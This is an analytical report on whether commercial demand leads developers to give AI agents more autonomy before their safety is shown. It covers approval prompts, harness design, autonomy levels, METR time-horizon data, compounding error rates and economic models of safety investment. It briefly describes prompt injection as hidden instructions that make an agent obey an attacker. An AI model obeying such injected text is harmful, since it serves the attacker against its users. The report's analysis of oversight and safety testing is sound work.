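# Does product demand push AI agents into use before they are shown to be safe?

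## What an AI agent is and who decides how freely it runs

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, for example by running code, calling other services, sending messages or changing records. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent works in a loop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes this loop as planning a step, taking it, observing the result, adjusting and repeating until the task is done or the agent needs human input. Businesses use agents mainly to write software and answer customers, but agents can also file expenses or shop online.

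Few organisations that use agents train the underlying models. Model providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train general-purpose models and sell access through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software use the model. Downstream developers use that access to build products. Deployers are organisations that put agents to work in their own systems or with their customers, using products they buy or build. Users give the agents tasks. Supervision uses up the time agents are supposed to save, so many people in this chain would like agents to have more autonomy, meaning that an agent is allowed to do more before a person must approve its actions or can step in. Who can grant that autonomy partly determines whether demand brings it into use before anyone has shown it to be safe.

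### One change to a customer record

Suppose a salesperson asks an agent to move a customer's renewal date back by a month. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that a model never runs anything itself. It outputs a structured request, with the name of a tool and the arguments for it, and other software carries the request out. Here the request would name a record-updating tool and give the customer, the field and the new date. The developer's program performs the update and returns the result to the model, which outputs either another request or a final answer. Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, but the vast majority of tool traffic goes to tools that its customers define and run.

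The provider therefore has indirect control over the renewal date. Training affects how readily the model requests a risky action and how often it stops to ask. Anthropic, for example, puts its model Claude into ambiguous situations during training and reinforces the choice to pause. The provider also writes a usage policy that sets out what customers may do with its models. But the model receives only a description of the record-updating tool and the results it returns, and the code that accesses the database belongs to someone other than the provider.

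That code is part of the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and a loop that keeps it working. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) treats the harness as a layer of governance as well as of engineering. The renewal date shows why, since the harness determines whether the update runs at once or waits behind an approval prompt, a request for a person to allow the agent's next action. The developer who writes the harness can also change the underlying model. *Configure Models in Agent Script*, a guide from the customer-management software company Salesforce, gives the example of an agent that specifies Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 but uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for the part that handles reservations. Neither provider's test of its own model would cover the combination.

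The deployer comes next, in this case the salesperson's employer. Salesforce's *Give Users Access to Create and Update Records with Agentforce Coworker* describes a toggle that lets the customer's administrator allow or block record changes through Salesforce's workplace agent. When the toggle is on, a user can change up to 15 records with one command. The agent works with the user's own permissions, but the software checks them only after the user confirms, so a salesperson who isn't allowed to edit renewal dates would see the change fail only after approving it.

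The user gives the instruction and clicks to confirm. Users aren't always employees, since customer-service agents take instructions from the public. Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions* therefore requires developers of add-on packages to declare whether each action is for employee-facing or service agents, and whether it returns nonpublic data.

Real supply chains are more complicated than this. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, adds platform providers and the makers of individual tools, and notes that one organisation may hold several roles. Anthropic, for example, sells models to developers and also sells Claude Code, a programming agent, to users.

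### Autonomy as a design choice

It is natural to assume that agents become more autonomous because they become more capable. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that the two can come apart. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement, then hold the model, the tools and the environment fixed and vary only the user's role. Their own example is a research report. For a salesperson with a hundred renewal dates to correct, the five levels would look roughly like this:

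| Level | User's role | How the work goes | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user works through the list; the agent looks up a contract or suggests a date | The user directs everything, and the agent acts only when invoked |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent agree a plan and divide the list | The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, asking about preferences and doubtful cases | The user can comment, pause and request changes, but may have no way to take over |
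| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets a missing password, a failure or a consequential change | The user approves or refuses at those points |
| 5 | Observer | The agent corrects the whole list and works around obstacles | The user can read the log and shut the agent off |

Commercial products already offer such choices as settings. *Run without user confirmation*, documentation from the workplace AI company Glean, says that a user in an interactive session must approve a confirmation card before each write action. A second setting in the same panel lets background and scheduled agents write automatically. The model is the same in both cases. *Permissions and Safety*, Salesforce's documentation for its coding agent, lists modes from "Ask every time" to "Bypass (trust all)". Auto-approval, which lets the agent act without an approval prompt, is off by default for tools that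 write data. A developer who turns it on must still approve deletions unless they change that setting too.

Feng and colleagues accept that capability still matters. An unsupervised agent that gets most renewal dates wrong is of little use to anyone. Their argument seems to be that capability limits how much autonomy is useful, and that people then choose how much to give the agent. They may give it much less than that limit, leaving what Anthropic calls a deployment overhang, or they may give it more.

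An agent's freedom depends on what it can access as well as its level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs unsupervised all day but has only a calculator, so it is highly autonomous but nearly harmless. IMDA also distinguishes autonomy from "action-space", the range of actions that tools and permissions allow. A customer who asks for a "more autonomous" agent may want fewer prompts, more access or both, and the danger grows fastest with both. The levels also describe how an agent is designed to be used, and people do not always use it that way. Feng and colleagues observe that if a user can approve a risky step with one click, a level 4 agent may be about as risky as a level 5 one.

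It is reasonable to want fewer prompts. In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and colleagues (2025) imagine a lawyer who tells an assistant to circulate a brief for comments, and the assistant sends it beyond the in-house team. Asking the lawyer first would have prevented the breach, but an assistant that asked about every email would lose the convenience people wanted from it.

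### What it takes to show that an agent is safe

The useful standard for "safe" is safety readiness, which means evidence that an agent's failures, with the configuration and permissions it has in use, are rare enough and recoverable enough for the stakes. The standard allows some failures because no agent is free of them. Meeting it involves three checks.

The tested configuration must match the deployed one. Anthropic argues against relying on tests of the model alone, because a well-trained model can still be exploited through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run and would lapse whenever the agent's tools or environment changed. IMDA advises deployers to test in conditions that mirror production, and suggests that a model update or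 a change in autonomy may call for a full review. By this standard, an administrator who switches on automatic writes has a new configuration to test, even though the developer has not changed the code.

An agent's measured failure rate must also be low enough for the stakes, and a rate that sounds low can be too high for a long task. If an agent errs on 1% of steps, and the errors are independent, a 50-step task has about a 40% chance of containing at least one error. A reviewer who catches nine in ten errors cuts that chance to about 5%. Results obtained with a person approving each step therefore don't show that the same agent is reliable when it runs alone. Feng and colleagues propose measuring the least user involvement an agent needs to reach a chosen score. This is a good way to find how much autonomy the agent can manage, but it doesn't show how much harm its failures do. An agent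 that completes 95% of its tasks unaided might leave the other 5% harmlessly unfinished, or it might delete a database. Telling these cases apart requires a safety evaluation, which tests whether the agent causes harm by mistake, through misuse or under attack. There is little evidence on one important kind of attack, prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent reads so that it obeys the attacker. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that there was no rigorous, standardised way to compare agents' resistance to it. Companies test their own systems by their own methods, without independent verification.

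Finally, someone must be able to stop a failure and undo it. A wrong renewal date is easy to correct if the system has kept the old one, unless the change has already triggered an invoice to the customer. IMDA describes how Dayos, an enterprise automation company, sorted its internal IT requests by the severity of a mistake, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of tickets without an engineer, subject to later audits. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and production deployments. The scheme is sensible, but reversibility is harder to judge than it seems. Dayos counts access requests as fully reversible, although revoking someone's access does not undo the disclosure of what they have already read.

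These checks deliberately leave out an agent's benefits, because a larger benefit can justify accepting a risk but doesn't show how large the risk is. In an engineering post, Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected outright a year earlier. It credits better safeguards and training with making failure less likely, but says the potential damage keeps growing. It also argues that the benefits lost by not deploying are now large enough to tip the balance heavily towards adoption, provided that products can be made safe. That may be right as a judgement about whether to deploy.

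### The causal claim and its rivals

This report examines a causal claim, that without demand from downstream developers, their customers and their users, a given degree of autonomy would have arrived later, or with more evidence of its safety. Showing that people wanted autonomous agents is not enough to establish this, since people want most products that sell. Nor is finding an unready agent in use, because it may have been deployed for some other reason. Demand could also bring a release forward without making it premature, if testing sped up as well.

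One of three rival explanations is that agents gained autonomy only because models improved, which made supervision less worthwhile, so people withdrew it. Anthropic's account of its own internal access fits this well, since no outside developer had to ask for anything. If this explanation is right, autonomy should rise with capability in much the same way whether or not customers press for it. That is hard to test because better models also create demand, so capability and demand will usually rise together.

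Competition among model providers is another possible explanation for early release. A provider that fears losing its lead may release an agent early to impress investors or to answer a competitor's launch. If so, the timing of releases should follow other providers' announcements more closely than customers' requests. This explanation also overlaps with the demand explanation, because providers compete partly for developers, and when they release early to win developers, they are responding to demand as well as to competitors.

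The last rival explanation is that providers sell agents themselves. A provider that does this is its own downstream developer, so the push need not come from an outside firm. If so, users' wishes still matter, but the supply chain is no longer part of the explanation, and new kinds of autonomy should appear first in the providers' own products. However, providers do not always give their own agents much autonomy. Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's Operator, an early agent from a leading provider, at level 2, where the user is a collaborator.

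Nobody can rerun the past few years without the customers, so the evidence has to be indirect. Four tests help to separate the explanations:

- Who moved first? If outside developers removed approval prompts before providers offered a way to do so, that favours pressure from downstream. If the providers' own agents led, it favours the last rival. A provider can also act on demand that it expects, so the order of events needs support from what people said and did at the time.
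- What had anyone evaluated at release? This test shows whether autonomy outran the evidence, whatever the cause. It depends on disclosure, which surveys such as the AI Agent Index track, and an unpublished test looks from outside just like a missing one.
- Did rules lead practice or follow it? A usage policy that permits something only after developers have made it common suggests that practice moved the rule. The provider may also have waited to learn from experience, so its stated reasons matter.
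- Did autonomy come sooner where competition was stronger? Developers with many close competitors should feel their customers' wishes most sharply. The comparison is fair only between uses with similar stakes. Coding tools face intense competition, but programmers can also test an agent's work and often reverse it, and that alone might explain why they let agents run more freely.

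## Why developers build products on unevenly capable models

Programmers can test an agent's code by running it, and this also helps make models good at writing code. Model providers improve agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits this method with driving gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. This is one reason capabilities are uneven, with models strong at some tasks and weak at others that look equally hard to a person.

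The unevenness can be large even within one kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents speed up the company's own research and where they still struggle. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. Someone who knew only that the agents were good at engineering could not have predicted either figure.

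The weaknesses are clearest in open-ended work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks with easily verified answers and performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a similar split when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release. The model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. The research organisation Epoch AI tried six models, including two of the strongest available, on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports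 that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Models are also improving at open-ended work, though from a lower base. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. But according to Newsroom America, newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. A developer therefore has to build on a model with serious weaknesses, knowing that some may soon shrink.

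### What a time horizon measures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the best-known measure of progress on checkable tasks, the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, but doesn't directly measure how long the agent can run by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete.

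*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

Even specialists have underestimated this trend. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January she forecast a longest horizon of about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, when she was working at METR, she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. She didn't take that number literally, since its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The growth rate is more certain than the level.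 *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

An agent with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the time on tasks of that length, and a customer who wants better odds has to give it much shorter ones. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. Many businesses would want 99%, but METR publishes no such figure, because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate,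 so the tasks that agents can do dependably should also get longer quickly, though they start out much shorter.

An average success rate also doesn't show which tasks fail. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. This is better for a developer than succeeding half the time on every task, because a developer who can find out which tasks always succeed can sell a product that does only those. Running the agent again helps with the tasks that gave mixed results, but not with those that always fail.

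METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs. They come with full instructions and clear criteria for success, and METR compares agents with someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that agents do far worse on the work companies give them. By Udinmwen's account, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but Naam's comparisons imply that they reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes. He calculates that benchmark-based estimates of the same models' horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks. That multiple is uncertain, because he reconstructs the benchmark horizons from a different index, and he acknowledges the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. But even if the true gap were five times smaller, a developer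 who planned a product around the benchmark would greatly overestimate the length of tasks its agents could handle.

### How errors add up over a long task

If an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step and errors are independent, it will complete about 60% of 50-step tasks without an error, but only about 37% of 100-step tasks (0.99^100). If the chance of error falls to 0.1% per step, it will complete about 90% of 100-step tasks without one.

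| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will usually fail a 100-step task, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will usually succeed, though someone watching only a few steps would struggle to tell them apart. Because a small improvement per step can make a whole category of product workable, developers have good reason to watch each new model closely.

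Real agents can also notice and correct their mistakes. An agent that repairs nine in ten of its errors before they matter in effect moves down a row in the table, from 99% to 99.9%. But to recover, an agent needs some sign that an error has happened, such as a failing test for a coding agent. An agent that moves a customer's renewal date to the wrong month gets no such sign, because the database accepts any valid date.

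One error can also lead to others. An agent that misreads a contract early on may apply the misreading to everything that follows. Suppose that in a 100-step task, an agent's error rate rises from 1% to 10% per step after its first mistake. A run that first goes wrong at step 50 will then contain about five more errors on average, instead of half an error. The success rate doesn't reflect these extra errors, because the chance of a flawless run is 37% either way.

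Errors at different steps probably aren't independent, because some tasks are much harder for an agent than others. If half of all tasks had a 2% error rate per step and the other half had none, the average would still be 1%, but 57% of 100-step runs would succeed instead of 37%. GPT-5's results look more like this uneven case. If it had failed at a constant rate for each minute of human work, its 50% horizon would imply 80% success on tasks of about 44 minutes. The measured figure was 25 minutes, which suggests that it failed some fairly short tasks for reasons other than small errors adding up. A developer can't prevent such failures just by keeping tasks short.

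Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose measuring an agent's reliability separately from its average accuracy. Their twelve metrics cover whether an agent gives consistent results when it repeats a task, whether it copes with small changes in conditions, and how predictable and severe its failures are. They tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. The paper dates from February 2026, so it doesn't cover the strongest current models, but it gives a reason to doubt that reliability improves as much as accuracy.

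### How to build a product on an unreliable agent

The safest way for a developer to use such an agent is to choose tasks whose results are quick to check. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time at a programming task that takes a person four hours. If checking the result takes 15 minutes, and a person does the task from scratch whenever the agent has failed, the average human time is 2 hours 15 minutes, so the customer saves almost half the labour. If checking takes two hours, the saving disappears. The market for an agent therefore depends heavily on how long its work takes to check, and a developer can have a sound product long before the agent is reliable.

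This calculation assumes that a failed attempt wastes only the time spent checking it. That's reasonable if the agent edits a separate copy of the code and a person decides whether to use it, but wrong if the agent does something irreversible before anyone checks its work, such as emailing customers.

Developers can also use ordinary software or people to cover an agent's weak spots. For a renewal-date agent, they could add a rule that rejects any change of more than three months, and have the agent pass contracts with unusual clauses to a salesperson. This can work well, but the developer has to find the weak spots first, and each case that goes to a person reduces the saving. The developer may also spend a month guarding against a mistake that the next model no longer makes.

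For that reason some developers build for a model that doesn't exist yet, and senior people at the model providers have encouraged them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the podcast *20VC* in April 2024 that startups could assume models would stay about as good as they were or keep improving rapidly, and that nearly all startups should plan for improvement. He warned that OpenAI would steamroll companies whose business was patching the current model's shortcomings. In April 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, advised founders on *Lenny's Podcast* to persist with products at the edge of what models could do, because a model a few months away would probably make them work. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, told Y Combinator's podcast in February 2026 that his team builds for the model six months away, and recommended that founders do the same.

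The advice has held up well as a prediction about capability. At the current doubling rate, a model released in six months would have about three times the time horizon of today's. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small trial that randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Fable 5 on speeding up a program that trains a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight. The trial covered only one task with an easily measured result, so it shows the benefit where models are already strong.

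A developer building for the next model could build the harness now and withhold the agent from customers, or require approval for its actions, until a better model arrived and passed its tests. The risk comes from launching with the autonomy that the next model is supposed to justify, because the developer then relies on a forecast instead of evidence about the agent in use. That forecast is mostly about what models will be able to do, but whether an agent is safe to release also depends on how badly the model fails.

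Altman's warning about patches could make this worse if developers apply it too broadly. A better model may well make a workaround for weak reasoning unnecessary, but a limit on deleting records is still needed, because a more capable agent with the same access can do as much harm when it errs. A small team that expects to throw away most of its scaffolding within months has little incentive to build either the workaround or the limit carefully.

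With this advice, model providers also helped create some of the demand they face. Altman, Weil and Cherny all spoke for companies that sell models, and a founder who followed their advice would soon ask for a more capable model and more freedom for the agent. That demand may still bring more autonomous agents into use sooner, but describing the providers as merely giving in to it would be misleading.

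### From good code to broad permissions

A coding agent needs to run commands to test its work, and the same access may let it delete files or reach a live database. Permissions apply to tools and data rather than to particular tasks, so a developer who grants access because the agent is good at one task has usually granted it for many others, which it may do less well.

Suppose an agent writes a program to correct renewal dates, and the program passes every test. The developer is impressed and gives the agent permanent write access to the customer database so that salespeople can make requests directly. One of them asks it to give an extra month to everyone affected by last week's outage. The agent must decide whether that includes customers who have cancelled or accepted a refund. It could write perfect code that changes the wrong accounts, and no test would flag the mistake. This request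 is closer to the nuanced instructions that Mythos 5 sometimes misread, even though the model solved software tasks that earlier public models could not.

Public discussion of AI progress makes this kind of mistake easier. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people widely share METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, although the chart measures software tasks. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A horizon two orders of magnitude below 27 hours would be about 16 minutes. It is therefore plausible that developers give agents too much access because the agents write good code. Finding out how often this happens would take records of the permissions developers grant and of what they tested first.

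Developers' own experience with coding agents may add to the temptation. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30% (study described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026). Evidently much of the extra code doesn't turn into extra products. One likely reason is that people still have to review the code, decide what is worth building and approve its release. If so, the obvious next step for a developer who wants to release more is to let agents do some of the reviewing and releasing. Those jobs take more judgement than writing code to a specification, and they are where a person would normally catch the agent's mistakes.

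But the same study found that downloads did not rise to match the extra releases. There may be too few people who want more software, in which case removing human approval would speed up releases without bringing in many more users. Developers might still remove it if they notice the backlog of unreviewed code more easily than the lack of customers.

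## Who gains from early release and who pays for failures

A developer tempted to drop human review will compare what the reviewer costs with what failures cost. But some of the damage may fall on other people, and the developer has less reason to count that part.

Say an agent completes a task 95% of the time. Each success is worth $40 and each failure does $400 of damage. A reviewer costs $10 a task and catches 90% of failures before they do any harm. Without review, the average task brings $38 of benefit and $20 of damage, a net gain of $18. With review, the damage falls to $2, and the net gain is $26 after paying the reviewer. Review is worth having if the developer pays for all the damage, but not if it pays for only half or a quarter:

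| Share of the damage the developer pays for | Gain per task without review | Gain per task with review |
|---|---|---|
| All | $18 | $26 |
| Half | $28 | $27 |
| A quarter | $33 | $27.50 |

A developer that pays for a quarter of the damage makes $5.50 more per task by dropping the reviewer. It would keep the reviewer only if it paid for more than about 56% of the damage.

As models improve, review will eventually cost more than the damage it prevents. In this example, that happens when the failure rate falls below 2.8%. But the developer, which pays for only a quarter of the damage, drops review at a failure rate of 11.1%, four times as high. At that point, the unreviewed agent earns the developer about $24 a task but loses about $9 a task once everyone's losses are counted. If failure rates halved every six months, better models would eventually justify ending review, but the developer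 would end it a year too early because others bear most of the losses.

Customers could prevent this. If the other three quarters of the damage falls on the people who buy the agent, review saves them $13.50 a task, so they could pay $10 more for a reviewed agent and still save $3.50. The developer would gain too. But customers will pay extra only if they know roughly how often the agent fails, and people who aren't customers can't offer to pay more.

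### When a rival may launch first

Competition can make a developer launch too early even if the developer pays for every failure. With the other figures unchanged, a weaker agent that succeeds 90% of the time loses $4 a task without review and gains $22 with it. Setting up review takes three months, and each customer would order one task a month for a year. A developer with no rivals would wait, then earn $198 per customer over the remaining nine months. Launching at once and adding review later would earn only $186, because the first three tasks would lose $4 each.

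If there is also more than about a 12% chance that a rival will launch during those three months and keep half the customers, the developer does better on average by launching at once. Doing so means accepting a small, certain loss to avoid the risk of a larger one.

This result depends on customers wanting the agent early and staying with the first one they adopt. If they would switch to a better agent in month four, the rival's head start would give it little advantage. So this kind of race is a response to demand. Model providers can face the same temptation, and OpenAI's safety framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

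### How providers and developers share the work of safety

An agent's safety depends on both the model and what the developer builds around it, though the example treats safety as one company's decision. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this as a game between a model provider and a downstream developer, called a domain specialist. A regulator may first set a minimum level of safety for either company. The two companies then agree how to split the revenue. Next, the provider invests in safety, and the developer sees the result and decides how much to add. Either company can walk away, and then neither earns anything.

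In the simplest version, safety is a single number and customers pay more for a safer product. The provider raises safety from zero to β₀ at a cost of β₀². The developer raises it from β₀ to β₁ at a cost of (β₁ − β₀)². Squaring the amounts makes each extra bit of safety cost more than the last. With revenue equal to β₁ and an even split that stays fixed, the profits are:

- Provider: β₁/2 − β₀²
- Developer: β₁/2 − (β₁ − β₀)²

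The developer moves last, so the solution starts with its choice. It gets half of every extra unit of revenue, and its marginal cost of safety is twice the amount it has already added, so it stops after adding 0.25. The provider expects this, faces the same calculation and also invests 0.25. The finished product has a safety level of 0.50, and each company earns 0.1875.

Both parties would earn more at a safety level of 1, with each contributing 0.50. They don't reach that level because each pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half the revenue that work brings in. A promise from the developer to do more wouldn't help, because the developer moves last and would gain by breaking it.

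Suppose the regulator requires the developer, but not the provider, to reach 0.45. The product already exceeds that level, but the rule lowers its safety from 0.50 to 0.45 because the provider now earns more by investing nothing. The developer must then do all the work, at a cost of 0.2025. Its half of the revenue is 0.225, so it still makes a profit of 0.0225, which is better than walking away. The provider also collects 0.225, up from the 0.1875 it earned before. Without the legal minimum, investing nothing would have been a bad move for the provider, because the developer would have added only 0.25.

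| Legal minimum | Provider adds | Developer adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.45 for the developer | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.023 |
| 1 for the developer | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the provider, 1 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 on the developer alone reduces safety. A minimum of 1 doubles safety, but the provider then does just enough to keep the developer in business and takes all the profit. Minimums on both companies double safety and leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part. Laufer and colleagues prove that in games with this kind of cost, whenever a fixed split gives both companies a share, some weak minimum on the developer reduces safety.

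In another version of the simulation, the companies invest in performance as well as safety. When only the developer has to meet a minimum safety level, the provider spends its money on performance and leaves safety to the developer. A provider of agents could plausibly do the same, concentrating on capability and counting on its customers to add approval prompts and permission limits. The model doesn't cover customers who want unsafe products, because its customers always pay more for safety. It shows that two companies can do too little about safety even when the market rewards it.

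### What competition between developers adds

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a more hopeful result with a model of one AI provider and several competing firms. His example is travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. The chatbot cuts their costs but may damage an agency's reputation by giving a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides how much training to add and competes with the other agencies. More safety data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

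Each agency has a target level of safety and makes up whatever the provider doesn't supply. The agencies do less when the provider does more, but total safety never falls.

The agencies also set a higher target than they would if they were maximising the industry's combined profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others, so part of its gain is profit that they lose. With five agencies selling moderately similar services (halfway along Tsoy's scale of similarity), his formulas imply that one agency's gain from cutting its accident costs is 2.3 times the industry's gain. If doubling the safety data halves accident costs, each agency's target in this example is about 50% higher than the one that would maximise combined profit.

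However, more competition can also reduce total investment in safety, because extra competitors lower each firm's sales and profits, and so its return on safety work. Firms can also invest more in safety than is best for the industry but still too little for everyone else, because industry profit leaves out any harm that the firms don't pay for.

The provider may do less safety work than would be best even for the industry, because the work helps every agency but the provider recovers only part of the benefit in fees. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates alone. Providers usually charge for API use by the token, a small piece of text, which makes the problem worse than it would be under a flat subscription. Per-token fees raise the cost of each extra sale, so agencies use the model less and the provider earns less from making it safer.

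Tsoy finds that a legal minimum for safety does not backfire. A minimum below the agencies' own target changes nothing, and a higher one increases total safety work, though a very strict one may drive firms to give up the technology. He attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simplified costs and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The order of events probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies fix the split before the provider invests, so a provider that cuts back keeps its share. In Tsoy's, they negotiate the fee afterwards, so a provider that has done little safety work has less to charge for. Tsoy's model is closer to the situation of a developer who can easily switch models, while the earlier one is closer to that of a developer who has built everything around a single provider.

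The hopeful result also depends on strong assumptions. The model assumes that downstream firms bear the costs of accidents, through lost reputation or penalties. It covers ordinary errors that more training can reduce, and excludes catastrophic risks. It also assumes that AI isn't useful enough for one firm to drive its competitors out of the market, which rules out much of what makes developers race.

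### When customers want safety and when they don't

Together, these models suggest that demand pushes vendors towards safety when buyers suffer from an agent's failures and can tell a safer agent from a riskier one. A company that buys an agent to correct renewal dates will hear from its customers when the dates are wrong. If two vendors offer such agents, the one whose agent makes fewer mistakes should win more business, much as in Tsoy's model.

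This effect is weaker for rare failures, because buyers learn little about them from experience. If an agent causes a disaster once in 10,000 tasks, a customer who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of never seeing one. If each disaster costs $1 million, the average cost is still $100 a task, far more than the $40 a successful task was worth in the earlier example. A customer who compares agents by trying them will notice which is faster and which asks for approval less often, but probably not which is more likely to cause a disaster. Published tests could provide that information if they were standardised enough for customers to compare agents.

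Providers have the least incentive to make an agent safe when its failures mainly hurt people who don't buy it. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies agents that work inside a user's account on someone else's platform, for example by shopping or making bookings. Such an agent may overload the platform, expose other people's data or make fraud harder to detect. The provider gets only part of the benefit of preventing these harms, so it spends too little on safety if users have an unconditional right to bring any agent onto the platform. But if the platform can block agents at will, developers won't invest in products that it could shut out once they are built.

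One proposed compromise is to certify agents. A platform could not refuse a certified agent merely for being automated, but it could still block uncertified ones. To be certified, an agent would have to meet set requirements, such as limiting how fast it sends requests, keeping records that others can audit, and letting the user withdraw permission. This would give developers a commercial reason to make agents safer even when their customers had no reason to ask for it, but it would require a test good enough to certify them.

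### Selling first and fixing later

Economists studied the early release of flawed software long before AI agents existed. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a company that chooses when to release a program and how much to spend on fixing it afterwards. Writing a patch costs about the same for a thousand customers as for a million. A larger market therefore makes later repairs cheaper per customer and gives the company a reason to release earlier with more bugs. With physical goods, the cost of repairs rises with the number sold. A carmaker that recalls a model, for example, has to repair every car.

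Arora and colleagues find that a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is probably because customers gain from having the product sooner and the company can't charge for all of that gain. In the 2003 version they add a competitor, and the company with the more valuable product then releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its first release has more bugs, but the company also spends more on patches. Releasing a flawed product early can therefore be good for customers, and competition can correct a monopolist's tendency to wait too long.

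In the invented example above, the agent that succeeds 95% of the time produces a net gain of $18 a task even without review. Waiting three months to set up review would cost $54 for each customer who uses the agent once a month, so the best plan for everyone is to launch at once and add review later. The agent that succeeds 90% of the time loses $4 a task without review, so it's better to wait until review is ready.

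The case for fixing problems after release is much weaker for agents that take irreversible actions. Agents are easy to update, since a developer can change the harness for every customer overnight and the provider can supply a better model. But a patch only prevents future failures, and can't recall an email or restore records that nobody backed up.

*The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting on Software* (August and Niculescu, 2013) considers another advantage of early release, that customers find and report defects. This should help with agents too, since real work will bring up situations that no test included. But customers report only the mistakes they notice, and they could miss a plausible but wrong renewal date for months.

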